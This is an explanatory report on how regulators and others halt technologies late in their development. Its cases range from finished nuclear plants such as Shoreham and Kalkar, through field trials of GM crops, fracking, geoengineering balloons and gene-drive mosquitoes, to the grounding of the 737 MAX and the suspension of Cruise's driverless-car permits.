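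### Three finished plants that never entered service

Shoreham, Zwentendorf and Kalkar are the usual examples of completed reactors stopped at the last moment, each by a different kind of decision.

The Long Island Lighting Company built the Shoreham nuclear plant about 60 miles east of Manhattan. The plant was originally estimated to cost $65 million but ended up costing nearly $5.5 billion, according to *Shoreham Nuclear Plant Construction Completed* by LIPA, the public authority that later took it over. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require plans for evacuating people around each reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it couldn't evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in planning. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county. In 1984 a federal appeals court helped opponents of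 nuclear plants everywhere by ruling that the NRC must hold a hearing, if anyone asks, on the results of emergency exercises before it licenses a plant, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984).

The NRC allowed low-power tests at Shoreham in 1985. In 1987 it changed its rules so that it could consider a utility's own emergency plan where local governments wouldn't cooperate, and in April 1989 it granted the plant a full-power licence. Earlier that year, the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar in return for higher electricity rates. That agreement ended Shoreham, but the emergency-planning requirement had given the county and state years in which to block the plant.

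Austria halted nuclear power nationwide through a referendum and a law, not a licensing decision. The Zwentendorf plant on the Danube was ready to start when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's government put it to a referendum on November 5, 1978, and about 50.5% voted against it. Parliament then banned nuclear power stations, and AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) lists Austria among the countries where nuclear power remains illegal.

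Licensing itself stopped the plant at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, a fast breeder reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumed. Germany's state governments license reactors on behalf of the federal government, and North Rhine-Westphalia issued Kalkar's permits in stages during construction. Builders finished the plant in the mid-1980s at a cost of about 7 billion marks. But the state government, which had turned against fast breeders, withheld the last permits, including the one for loading fuel.

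The federal government wanted the Kalkar reactor to open and tried to instruct the state how to handle the licensing. In 1990 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state had to follow such instructions. The federal research minister nevertheless announced the end of the project in March 1991, after its backers had paid for years to maintain an idle plant. Cheap uranium had also made a breeder reactor less useful. The state never had to issue a final refusal, because the reactor could not run without the state's permits.

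Germany didn't build another fast breeder power station. Withholding permits for one plant could end the whole line of development there because there was only one plant. In an industry with many rival products, like medicines, the same decision would have stopped only one applicant.

### Did licensing halt nuclear power in the United States?

Jeffrey Heninger argues in the case study by AI Impacts, a research group, that even if the NRC never refused an operating licence for good, it could still have stopped new plants by making them too slow and expensive to build. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. Heninger blames increasingly strict safety rules, especially rules that changed during construction, which could force a company to redesign or rebuild work it had already paid for. Apart from two reactors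 at Vogtle in Georgia, nobody has completed an American power reactor begun after 1978.

Environmental Law Reporter (1981) predicted that two court rulings would worsen what it called the "licensing logjam". Both gave the public a larger part in licensing, and one required the NRC to hold a hearing, if anyone requested it, before amending a reactor's permit or licence.

Heninger also estimates what nuclear electricity would cost under different rules. The calculation starts from $150 per megawatt-hour for a new American plant and assumes that construction accounts for 80% of that, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. At that rate, construction would cost $30 per megawatt-hour, and adding the $30 of other costs gives $60, compared with $70–160 for coal and $40–70 for natural gas.

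This probably overstates the effect of regulation. South Korea has different rules, but it has also built similar reactors one after another with experienced crews. Even at $60, a nuclear plant would have no clear advantage over gas. Heninger leaves open whether activists set out to slow nuclear power or the NRC had no incentive to help anyone build it.

Utilities had other reasons to cancel reactors. They had ordered them in the 1960s and early 1970s, when American electricity demand was growing by about 7% a year. Growth fell sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and many utilities no longer needed the plants. Interest rates then rose, and the rate banks charged their best customers passed 20% in 1980. TIME's count of 100 cancelled plants begins in 1974, five years before Three Mile Island, so the accident and the rules that followed it can't have started the decline.

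Builders also managed some projects badly. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found that factors outside the reactor hardware, such as the supervision of workers, accounted for more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 (*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, 2020). The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Regulation also affects these costs, though, because a site needs more supervisors and engineers if the rules keep changing or the NRC demands more checks.

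Comparing the United States with France partly tests whether licensing made reactors more expensive. Korzekwa, drawing on work by Peter Lang (2017), reports that nuclear plants in both countries got cheaper with experience until about 1970. Costs then rose in both, but much more gradually in France, whose government strongly supported nuclear power. Something other than American licensing must have contributed to the increase, but licensing could still have mattered a good deal, since costs rose more in the United States. Korzekwa adds that building fewer plants slowed learning, which kept later plants expensive.

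Combined licences removed much of the risk of a late refusal, but the projects at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer in South Carolina both had them and still ran into trouble. Costs at Vogtle rose to more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In 2017 the owners of V.C. Summer's two reactors, which were similar to Vogtle's, abandoned them after spending about $9 billion. Both projects had serious design and construction problems, and their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt.

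On this evidence, licensing was one substantial cause of a pause in new reactor construction that lasted more than three decades. It probably did the most damage to projects already at risk from high interest rates and weak demand. It did not halt nuclear power, since reactors built before the pause still produce about a fifth of American electricity.

### Faster reviews since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. To enforce the deadline, the order called for caps on the hourly fees the agency can collect. It didn't make approval automatic if the NRC ran late. Other orders that month called for at least three prototype reactors to achieve criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, by July 4, 2026, and the Department of Energy revised its own approval process to help developers meet that goal.

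The NRC has since moved quickly. In September 2026 it approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. The agency's announcement, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026), reports that the review took 14 months and finished four months early. In November the NRC approved its third advanced-reactor construction permit of the year, for Long Mott, a four-reactor plant at a Dow chemical site in Texas (NRC, 2026).

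Both projects use the older two-step procedure, which requires a separate operating licence after construction, so a late refusal is possible again. One advantage of the procedure is that a company with a new design can start building before it has settled every detail.

A permit doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built, either. Simon August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over Nuclear Oversight* that Dow said receiving the permit was not a final decision to build. If Dow abandons the project, Long Mott will join the plants that stopped for reasons other than a refusal.

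The Department of Energy's route has also produced a working reactor, Oklo's Groves test reactor in Texas. Groves, which is separate from Aurora, reached criticality in August 2026, less than a year after groundbreaking. World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reports that in November the department removed the last restriction on operating it. The NRC issued a rule in October that lets companies use data from such reactors in commercial licence applications, though the agency must still judge safety independently. Companies can thus get evidence from a small reactor before anyone builds a large one, which the old procedure encouraged much less.

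These approvals are too recent to show whether faster reviews are less careful. They do suggest that much of the earlier delay was avoidable, unless the NRC has stopped checking things that matter.

### When delay becomes a halt

Delay costs more when interest rates are high, because a company pays interest on everything it has borrowed but earns nothing from the plant until it opens. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion at the start of each year for five years to build a reactor, and expects the finished plant to be worth $8 billion on the day it opens. The table shows what the utility would owe on that day.

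| Interest rate | Opens on time | Opens three years late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | $5.6 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 12% | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion |

At 4%, the utility still comes out ahead after a three-year delay. At 12%, the same delay turns a profit of $0.9 billion into a loss of $2 billion, even if the regulator eventually approves everything and asks for no changes. A utility that expects such a delay won't start the project. (In practice a delay usually adds wages and redesign costs as well, and a higher interest rate also lowers what the plant is worth.)

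A licensing delay is less likely to stop a plant once it is built. The construction money is already spent, so opening the plant makes sense as long as it will earn more than it costs to run. Byron's owner therefore had good reason to wait out a nine-month refusal. A longer delay can still stop a finished plant if the owner runs short of cash or a government uses the time to arrange for the plant to be abandoned, as happened at Shoreham and Kalkar.

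Delays can therefore stop reactor construction, mainly by discouraging companies from starting new plants. This can be partly reversed. If interest rates fall, reviews speed up or a government lends at low rates, some projects become worth building again, as long as there are still companies and workers who know how to build them.

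## When have field trials ended in a refusal?

A field trial puts much less money at stake than a nearly finished reactor like Byron, because a company or research team tests a new crop, drilling method or insect at a few outdoor sites before anyone has built an industry around it. If sunk costs were the main thing keeping regulators from refusing, field trials should end in refusals fairly often.

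Five well-known programmes ended in some kind of stop: genetically modified (GM) crops in Britain, shale gas in England, two balloon tests for cooling the climate, and a mosquito project in Burkina Faso. They can't be used to estimate how often trials are stopped, because they are well known partly for having stopped, but they help show what makes a government or sponsor stop at this stage. Measured harm led to the refusal of two of the British crops and contributed to the halt in shale gas. The balloon tests and the mosquito release stopped before anyone had results from them.

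### The Farm Scale Evaluations

In the late 1990s, seed companies told the British government that they intended to sell beet, maize and oilseed rape engineered to survive a weedkiller. Farmers can spray these crops after they come up and kill almost every other plant in the field. The crops had already passed most of the regulatory checks. But English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, worried that such thorough weeding would leave less food for insects and birds, and in 1998 the government agreed to test this before anyone grew the crops commercially.

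The test compared two ways of farming. According to *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, researchers split each field in two and randomly chose which half got the GM variety. Commercial farmers managed both halves as they normally would, using the companies' recommended weedkiller on the GM half. Squire, in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, says the team needed 60 to 75 fields per crop to detect an effect despite differences in weather and soil. The team eventually used 266 fields, counting those for a fourth crop, winter oilseed rape, according to *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*.

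The main trials ran from 2000 to 2002. Protesters damaged some sites and attacked some farmers' property, but Squire, one of the scientists, reports that the team lost very little data.

Heard, Hawes and colleagues (2003), in *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, found that the effect on weeds differed by crop. In beet and spring rape, weeds in the GM halves of fields had between a sixth and a third of the mass of those in the conventional halves, and shed correspondingly fewer seeds. Afterwards, the soil held about 20% fewer weed seeds. But in maize, the GM halves had 82% more weed mass late in the season, and their weeds shed 87% more seeds.

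Insect numbers rose and fell with weed numbers. CORDIS's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* reports that researchers counted more bees and butterflies in conventional beet and rape than in the GM versions, but more in GM maize than in conventional maize. Campaigners for and against GM crops both claimed that the results supported them.

The researchers designed the trials to test whether the two kinds of farming differed and to estimate by how much, but nobody had decided in advance how large a loss of weeds would justify a refusal. The government's advisers, and then ministers, had to make that judgement.

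### Beet and rape refused, maize approved

In January 2004, the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment, the government's scientific adviser on GM organisms, concluded that growing the beet and spring rape as in the trials would harm weeds, and that the loss of weeds would probably harm farmland birds and other animals further up the food chain. It found no such harm from the maize. In its note, reproduced in SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results* (2004), the committee limited these conclusions to the weedkiller regimes that the researchers tested, and added that a conventionally bred crop with the same weedkiller tolerance would probably have had similar effects.

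The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, largely followed this advice in her statement to Parliament on March 9 (Hansard, 2004). European Union member states decided together whether to allow such crops to be grown commercially. She said Britain would oppose growing the beet and rape anywhere in the Union if farmers were to manage them as in the trials. It would accept the maize if farmers managed it as in the trials or in some other way that did no harm, and if the company studied how weedkiller use on ordinary maize was changing.

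The second condition came from a dispute over the comparison. Many farmers in the trials had sprayed their conventional maize with atrazine, a weedkiller the EU was about to phase out. Atrazine was so effective that almost any alternative would look good for wildlife. The House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison invalid and wanted no commercial planting until researchers had repeated the trial, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). Beckett replied that a separate analysis, published in *Nature* on the same day as the committee's report, had addressed the problem and that the result still stood. But the committee had a point, since a new product that is compared with current practice can pass a gate because current practice is bad.

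British farmers never grew the maize commercially. Bayer CropScience dropped the variety it owned, Chardon LL, three weeks after the approval. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports the company's complaint that details of the conditions were still missing, and that another "open-ended period of delay" would make a five-year-old variety unprofitable. The environment minister, Elliot Morley, answered that the government assessed safety and left the rest to the market. A government study had already found that existing GM crops offered British farmers only small benefits. India Environment Portal reports that Bayer also had no plans to seek a European licence for the winter rape, although it sold that crop in North America.

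Ministers refused the beet and rape but not the maize because the trial results differed, which makes these decisions a good example of field trial evidence leading to a refusal. Public opposition clearly affected the outcome too. A government-sponsored national debate in 2003 had found general unease and little support for early commercial growing. But the public was hardly more enthusiastic about the maize, so if opposition alone had been decisive, ministers would have refused it as well. Opposition probably did more to bring about the trials and to make Britain an unattractive market afterwards.

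The refusal did not spread widely to other countries. Farmers in the United States were already growing over 39 million hectares of GM crops in 2002, according to a paper by Monsanto scientists in BCPC's *The Environmental Impact of GM Crops* (2003). They began planting herbicide-tolerant sugar beet widely in 2008, and within a few years it made up about 95% of the country's sugar beet crop. Squire notes that countries already growing such crops had done no ecological studies on the scale of these trials, so their regulators had approved the crops without seeing comparable evidence of harm.

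Beckett told Parliament that the best and worst crops for wildlife in the trials were both conventional. The government could refuse permission for a GM crop because it was new, but it had far less control over an older crop that did more damage.

### Gene-edited crops return under different rules

More than twenty years later, British farmers still don't grow GM crops commercially. Gene-edited crops now have a separate, easier regulatory route. Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA, whereas the crops in the trials carried genes from other organisms.

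England's new rules took effect on November 13, 2025, according to the government's *Precision breeding register* (2025). They so far cover only plants, and they apply to genetic changes that could also have arisen naturally. Before a field release, a developer sends the government a notice describing the plant. Rothamsted Research, which had helped run the Farm Scale Evaluations, obtained the first marketing notice for a crop under these rules. The *Precision bred organism marketing notice* (2026) describes a barley with more fat in its tissues, which Rothamsted hopes will make livestock more productive and reduce their methane emissions. In September 2026, Rothamsted gave notice of a field release of gene-edited oilseed rape with larger seeds, according to a *Precision breeding release notice* (2026).

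The EU adopted similar rules in June 2026, which will apply from July 2028, according to the European Commission. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as ordinary plants once officials verify that they qualify. More heavily altered plants will still need a risk assessment and authorisation. EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026) reports that the Parliament insisted on excluding herbicide-tolerant plants from the easier route, so plants with the trait that did badly in the British trials will still need that assessment and authorisation.

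Legislators exempted a group of newer products from the process that had made GM crops so hard to sell. This did not overturn the 2004 decision, which concerned particular crops and weedkillers.

### A tremor threshold for shale gas

Fracking extracts gas from shale by pumping fluid into the rock at high pressure to crack it. In 2011 the company Cuadrilla fracked a well near Blackpool, in north-west England, and set off tremors of magnitude 2.3 and 1.5. The government stopped the work, then allowed fracking again in December 2012 under a "traffic light" rule. If a tremor reached magnitude 0.5, the operator had to stop injecting fluid, reduce the pressure and wait before continuing.

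Few people would notice a tremor of that size. The government chose a low threshold in the hope that small tremors would give warning of larger ones. The threshold was much stricter than some abroad. Alberta's regulator, for example, ordered companies in one shale area to stop at magnitude 4.0. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground movement, so a tremor of 4.0 moves the ground about 3,000 times as much as one of 0.5.

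Cuadrilla also needed planning permission for its next site, Preston New Road. Lancashire's county councillors refused it in 2015, but a government minister overruled them the following year. The company began fracking there in October 2018 and had to pause repeatedly because of tremors above the limit, but each pause only delayed the work. Cuadrilla complained that the rule prevented it from testing the well properly and asked for a higher limit, which the government refused.

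On August 26, 2019, a magnitude 2.9 tremor shook houses around Cuadrilla's site. It moved the ground about 250 times as much as a tremor at the limit that triggered a mandatory pause. Cuadrilla had not injected any fluid for more than two days, so the required pause had not prevented the tremor. A limit of this kind works only if the danger subsides when the activity stops, but underground stress can keep building or spreading for some time after pumping stops.

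The regulator, then called the Oil and Gas Authority, concluded that it couldn't reliably predict how large such tremors would be. In November 2019 the government announced that it would presume against consenting to any more fracking in England. The traffic-light rule had let a company resume after each pause, but now it could not start at all unless the evidence improved. The tremor may not have been the only reason for the decision. A general election was less than six weeks away, and fracking was unpopular in several constituencies the government hoped to win.

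The events of 2022 make it easier to distinguish the role of evidence from that of politics. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up gas prices, and in September Liz Truss's new government lifted the moratorium. It argued that Britain should use every means of increasing its oil and gas production, according to Keating's *Government moves to lift fracking ban in England*. The same day, it published a British Geological Survey review, which had found that tremors caused by fracking were still difficult to forecast. In October the Labour opposition forced a vote in Parliament on banning fracking. The government won, but many of its own members refused to support it. Truss resigned the next day, and The Guardian calls the episode the final straw for her government.

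Rishi Sunak, the next prime minister, restored the moratorium within days. The Grantham Research Institute's *Institute responds to UK Government announcement that it intends to ban fracking* links this to the Geological Survey's finding that fracking can cause earthquakes large enough to damage buildings. But Truss's government had the same review when it lifted the moratorium. The differences five weeks later were a new prime minister and evidence of how members of Parliament would vote.

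The moratorium was still in place in mid-2026. In Parallel Parliament's *Fracking* (2026), a minister says that it continues to apply to existing licences, while a new Energy Independence Bill would stop new ones from being issued. Until Parliament puts a ban into law, a later government could lift the moratorium as Truss did.

It also covers only fracking above a certain volume of fluid. In a parliamentary debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a speaker complained that Europa, an oil and gas company, could use a smaller "proppant squeeze" at Burniston in North Yorkshire to crack rock for gas in much the same way. Another company, Egdon Resources, had already won permission for one in Lincolnshire. In its *Government revised response* (2026), the UK Government promised to keep low-volume fracking under review. Friends of the Earth's *Tell the government* reports that the North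 Yorkshire plan has since been stopped, though Europa may appeal.

Shale became the source of most natural gas in the United States, where landowners often own the gas beneath their property and receive a share of the income. In Britain the state owns the gas, so people living near a well bear most of the disturbance but receive little of the money. This difference, as well as the earthquakes, probably contributed to the weak support for fracking in England.

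### SPICE and SCoPEx

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spreading fine particles in the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it at a scale that would affect the climate. Two university projects planned small outdoor tests and set up their own gates first, and neither test took place.

The British project, SPICE, began in 2010 with public research funding. Part of the project was an equipment test in which a balloon tethered a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk would spray water through a hose. The water could not have affected the climate, but engineers wanted to learn whether a much longer hose might one day deliver particles at an altitude of about 20 kilometres.

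The research councils paying for SPICE appointed an independent panel to advise them before the test. The panel used five criteria:

- The team had identified the safety risks and reduced them to an acceptable level.
- The test complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team had explained the project's nature and purpose clearly.
- It had described possible future uses and their effects, and arranged to review them.
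- It had found ways to learn what the public and other interested groups thought.

In 2011 the panel was satisfied about safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three criteria. The councils postponed the test that September, while dozens of campaign groups were calling for its cancellation. The councils treated the decision as a delay, and the team continued its laboratory and computer studies.

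The project's leader, Matthew Watson, called off the balloon test in May 2012. The main reasons he gave were that people involved with the project had applied for a patent on related technology, which created a possible conflict of interest, and that there were no agreed rules for governing geoengineering research. The panel had not demanded cancellation, but its postponement gave the team time to examine problems, including the patent, that a simple safety check would have missed.

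Harvard's project, SCoPEx, had a more ambitious final stage, in which researchers wanted to release up to two kilograms of material, probably powdered chalk, from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how the particles behaved. They planned to test the balloon and its instruments over northern Sweden first, without releasing anything.

An advisory committee that Harvard had set up in 2019 was reviewing the project when the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and several Swedish environmental groups objected. They argued that the project was a step towards a dangerous technology and that nobody had consulted them. In March 2021 the committee recommended postponing the equipment flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, due to launch the balloon, also pulled out. The flight never happened, and Harvard announced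 in March 2024 that the experiment was over. The lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, had decided to stop pursuing it.

Both of these gates covered questions of consent and purpose that a test with a few litres of water or an empty balloon could not resolve. Opponents thought this was appropriate because they feared that each successful test would make full deployment easier to justify. Supporters of the research replied that this blamed small tests for full deployment, which nobody had proposed. Korzekwa points out that the opposition is circular, because critics cite the lack of evidence that geoengineering is safe, but that evidence is lacking partly because they have prevented experiments.

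The city council of Alameda, California, made a clearer refusal in 2024. It voted to end tests in which University of Washington researchers sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in the city to study ways of brightening clouds. The council did so even though the city's own consultants had found no measurable health risk to people nearby.

These stops slowed outdoor research without ending it. In 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including several small outdoor experiments. Private companies have also begun working on the technology, and a university committee may find some of them harder to stop.

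### Target Malaria

Target Malaria, an international research project funded mainly by the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, wants to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria. A gene drive passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, rather than about half as a normal gene does, so it can spread through a wild population even if it makes females infertile. In laboratory cages, one such drive wiped out mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations.

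A gene drive doesn't suit an ordinary staged trial, because a small release may not stay small. The project therefore planned to begin with modified mosquitoes that couldn't spread their genes for long:

| Stage | Mosquitoes | How long the change should last in the wild | What happened in Burkina Faso |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sterile males | Until the released males die | Release at Bana in 2019 |
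| 2 | Fertile males whose offspring are mostly male | A limited number of generations | Release at Souroukoudingan in August 2025, then a government stop |
| 3 | Mosquitoes with a gene drive | Potentially indefinitely | No release |

The 2019 release of about 6,400 modified male mosquitoes was meant mainly to give the team practice and to measure how the insects behaved. The modified males survived less well and travelled less far than unmodified ones. These results were useful but gave no reason to stop, since this strain was never intended to control malaria.

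The country's biosafety agency approved the next stage, and on August 11, 2025 the team released about 16,000 mosquitoes. A week later the authorities ordered it to suspend its work. On August 22 the research ministry ended the project's activities nationwide and ordered the team to destroy its samples. The team had not had time to collect meaningful results, and the ministry cited no harm from the release.

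Local campaigners had opposed the project for years. They objected to foreign organisations testing a technology on Burkinabè villages, and some also spread false claims that the mosquitoes carried disease or would sterilise people. The military government, in power since 2022, had made national independence a central theme, and it is hard to separate its own motives from the campaigners' influence. The biosafety agency had allowed the stage to begin, so the government's decision to stop it plainly came from outside the staged process.

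Target Malaria lost more than a decade of work in Burkina Faso when the country ended its project, though research continues elsewhere. Scientists in a secure laboratory in Tanzania have engineered mosquitoes compatible with a gene drive. In Brazil, the British company Oxitec sells modified mosquitoes without a gene drive to control the species that spreads dengue. Burkina Faso's decision may still have affected gene drive work in other countries, because few have both the laboratories and a government willing to host the first release.

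### What decided these cases

The table separates the evidence at the time of each stop from the person or body that made it final.

| Trial | Evidence at the time | Who ended it | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GM beet and spring rape | Far fewer weeds and seeds | British ministers | Widely grown in North America |
| GM maize | More weeds than in conventional maize | Bayer | Widely grown in the Americas |
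| English shale gas | A tremor of 2.9 and no reliable way to predict the next | British ministers | Source of most US gas |
| SPICE balloon | None from the test | The research team | Small outdoor studies funded since |
| SCoPEx | None from the test | The lead researcher | Small outdoor studies funded since |
| Target Malaria | No result yet from the second release | Burkina Faso's government | Laboratory work continues |

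All of these projects faced organised opposition, so opposition alone can't explain why some trial results affected the decision and others didn't. Opposition mattered most when the person deciding had little to lose by stopping. British ministers gave up small expected benefits when they refused GM beet, and a university that cancels a balloon flight loses one experiment. The Grantham Research Institute doubts that English shale gas would have lowered prices.

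The sponsors also often had little commercial reason to fight for the trials. Bayer had other markets, and neither balloon team had a customer. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year, about a thousand times its cost. But nobody could collect much of that as profit, so no large company fought for the tests. Cuadrilla did fight, and persuaded one government to lift the moratorium, but that government fell within weeks.

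A refusal that does little harm to the decision-maker can do great harm to others. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. If gene drives would work, a long delay could lead to many deaths, a loss that the money spent on the trial doesn't measure. But a gene drive that caused serious ecological damage might be impossible to recall, which is a strong reason to stop early. The August 2025 decision came before the trial had produced evidence on either possibility.

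None of these stops ended a technology everywhere, but within one country they have lasted longer than most of the delays in medicine or reactor licensing. Britain has gone more than two decades without commercial GM crops, and England has not resumed high-volume fracking since 2019. Hardly anyone had a strong reason to keep asking for permission, because no finished plant was sitting idle and few workers or customers depended on the product.

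## Can permission be taken back once a product is in use?

Regulators have quickly withdrawn permission for products already in use. In March 2019, aviation authorities around the world took Boeing's newest model out of service within three days of a crash. The airliner had much that the field trials lacked and that should have made it very hard to stop, including a factory building more of them, paying passengers, and airlines that had planned their schedules around it. California has since ordered one company's driverless cars off all its roads and another's off its freeways, both with immediate effect.

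These reversals took far less time than the withdrawal of a medicine like Makena.

### What the FAA missed in the 737 MAX

American airlines can't fly a new model until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The agency certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The MAX was a new version of a plane that first flew in 1967, so the FAA amended the old certificate and looked mainly at what had changed. It also left much of the checking to Boeing, because it has too few engineers to examine every part of a modern aircraft. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf, and by the end of the MAX's certification, it had delegated most of the plans for showing that the plane met the rules.

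The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. In the first design, MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time and needed two kinds of sensor reading before it acted. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The new version relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle at which the plane met the air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

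The FAA never assessed this final version as a whole. An international review that the agency commissioned found in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached separate groups of officials in fragments. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play the system down, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. The FAA group that sets pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual without knowing how much Boeing had expanded it. In January 2021, in an agreement to avoid prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived this group. (A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.)

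### Two crashes and a grounding

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the automatic movement of the tail, and Boeing began rewriting the software. An internal FAA analysis in December estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

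China's regulator grounded the MAX the next day, and Indonesia soon did the same. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on March 12. That evening the FAA's acting head said the agency's review still gave no basis for grounding the plane. The United States grounded it on March 13, a few hours after Canada. The FAA cited satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site suggesting that the two flights had behaved alike.

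Countries usually follow the regulator in the country where a plane was designed, because it has most of the technical information. If they had done so with the MAX, it would have flown for longer. China alone had about a quarter of the nearly 390 planes in service. By the time the FAA grounded the MAX, most of the fleet was already on the ground and the agency was almost alone in defending the plane.

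The authorities disagreed mainly about what to do before the cause of the crashes was known. The FAA wanted evidence of a common cause before grounding a plane it had certified. China's regulator considered two crashes of a new model in five months reason enough to ground it until someone could explain them. Caution may not have been China's only motive, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time. But its approach was safer whatever the motive, and a single worldwide regulator that followed the FAA's approach would have acted later.

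The FAA lifted its grounding order after 20 months, on November 18, 2020. Boeing had to change MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time the plane's angle becomes too steep, and never moves the tail further than pilots can counteract with the control column. Boeing also had to reroute some wiring, and airlines had to train their pilots in simulators. European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews and allowed flights again in January 2021. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

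The grounding therefore only delayed the MAX. It cost Boeing roughly $20 billion and stopped production for several months in 2020. But the company had orders for thousands of MAXs, and its customers would have waited years for the rival Airbus, so almost everyone involved wanted the plane repaired rather than abandoned.

The FAA acted faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon without killing anyone. The agency grounded 171 planes the following day, before investigators knew the cause. The planes began flying again about three weeks later, after inspections.

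### California's permits

Two state agencies regulate driverless cars in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars are safe enough for public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers for rides.

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require companies to go through these stages in order and complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The earlier rules had no such mileage requirement. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver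 in June 2026. Only six had ever received one to test without a driver, and three had received one to deploy without a driver.

A deployment permit covers only the areas, types of road, speeds and other conditions that the company listed in its application. Each expansion, such as adding a new type of road, is a smaller gate of its own, because the company has to apply again and can't start until the DMV approves.

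The commission's gate is narrower, because its staff mainly check whether a company has an adequate plan for protecting passengers. In 2026 San Diego's public transport agency objected to an expansion by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. The agency warned that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and pointed to a power cut in San Francisco the previous December. Staff approved the expansion. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that road safety is the DMV's responsibility and that the agency's other complaints challenged policies the commission had already settled. An objection made to the wrong agency can therefore fail without anyone deciding whether it is right.

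Before 2026 the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it did this to just two companies. The first was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The company got its permit back, lost it again over its test drivers, and got it back once more, but by 2026 it had moved its operations out of California.

### Cruise loses its permit

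The second company was Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM). On August 10, 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless services throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV didn't want to take the company off the road entirely, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

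On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. Its two main grounds were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department accused Cruise of showing officials a video that stopped before the dragging, and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

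Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. But the firm also found that employees had not mentioned the dragging to them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had left the dragging out of a written crash report, and paid a $500,000 fine.

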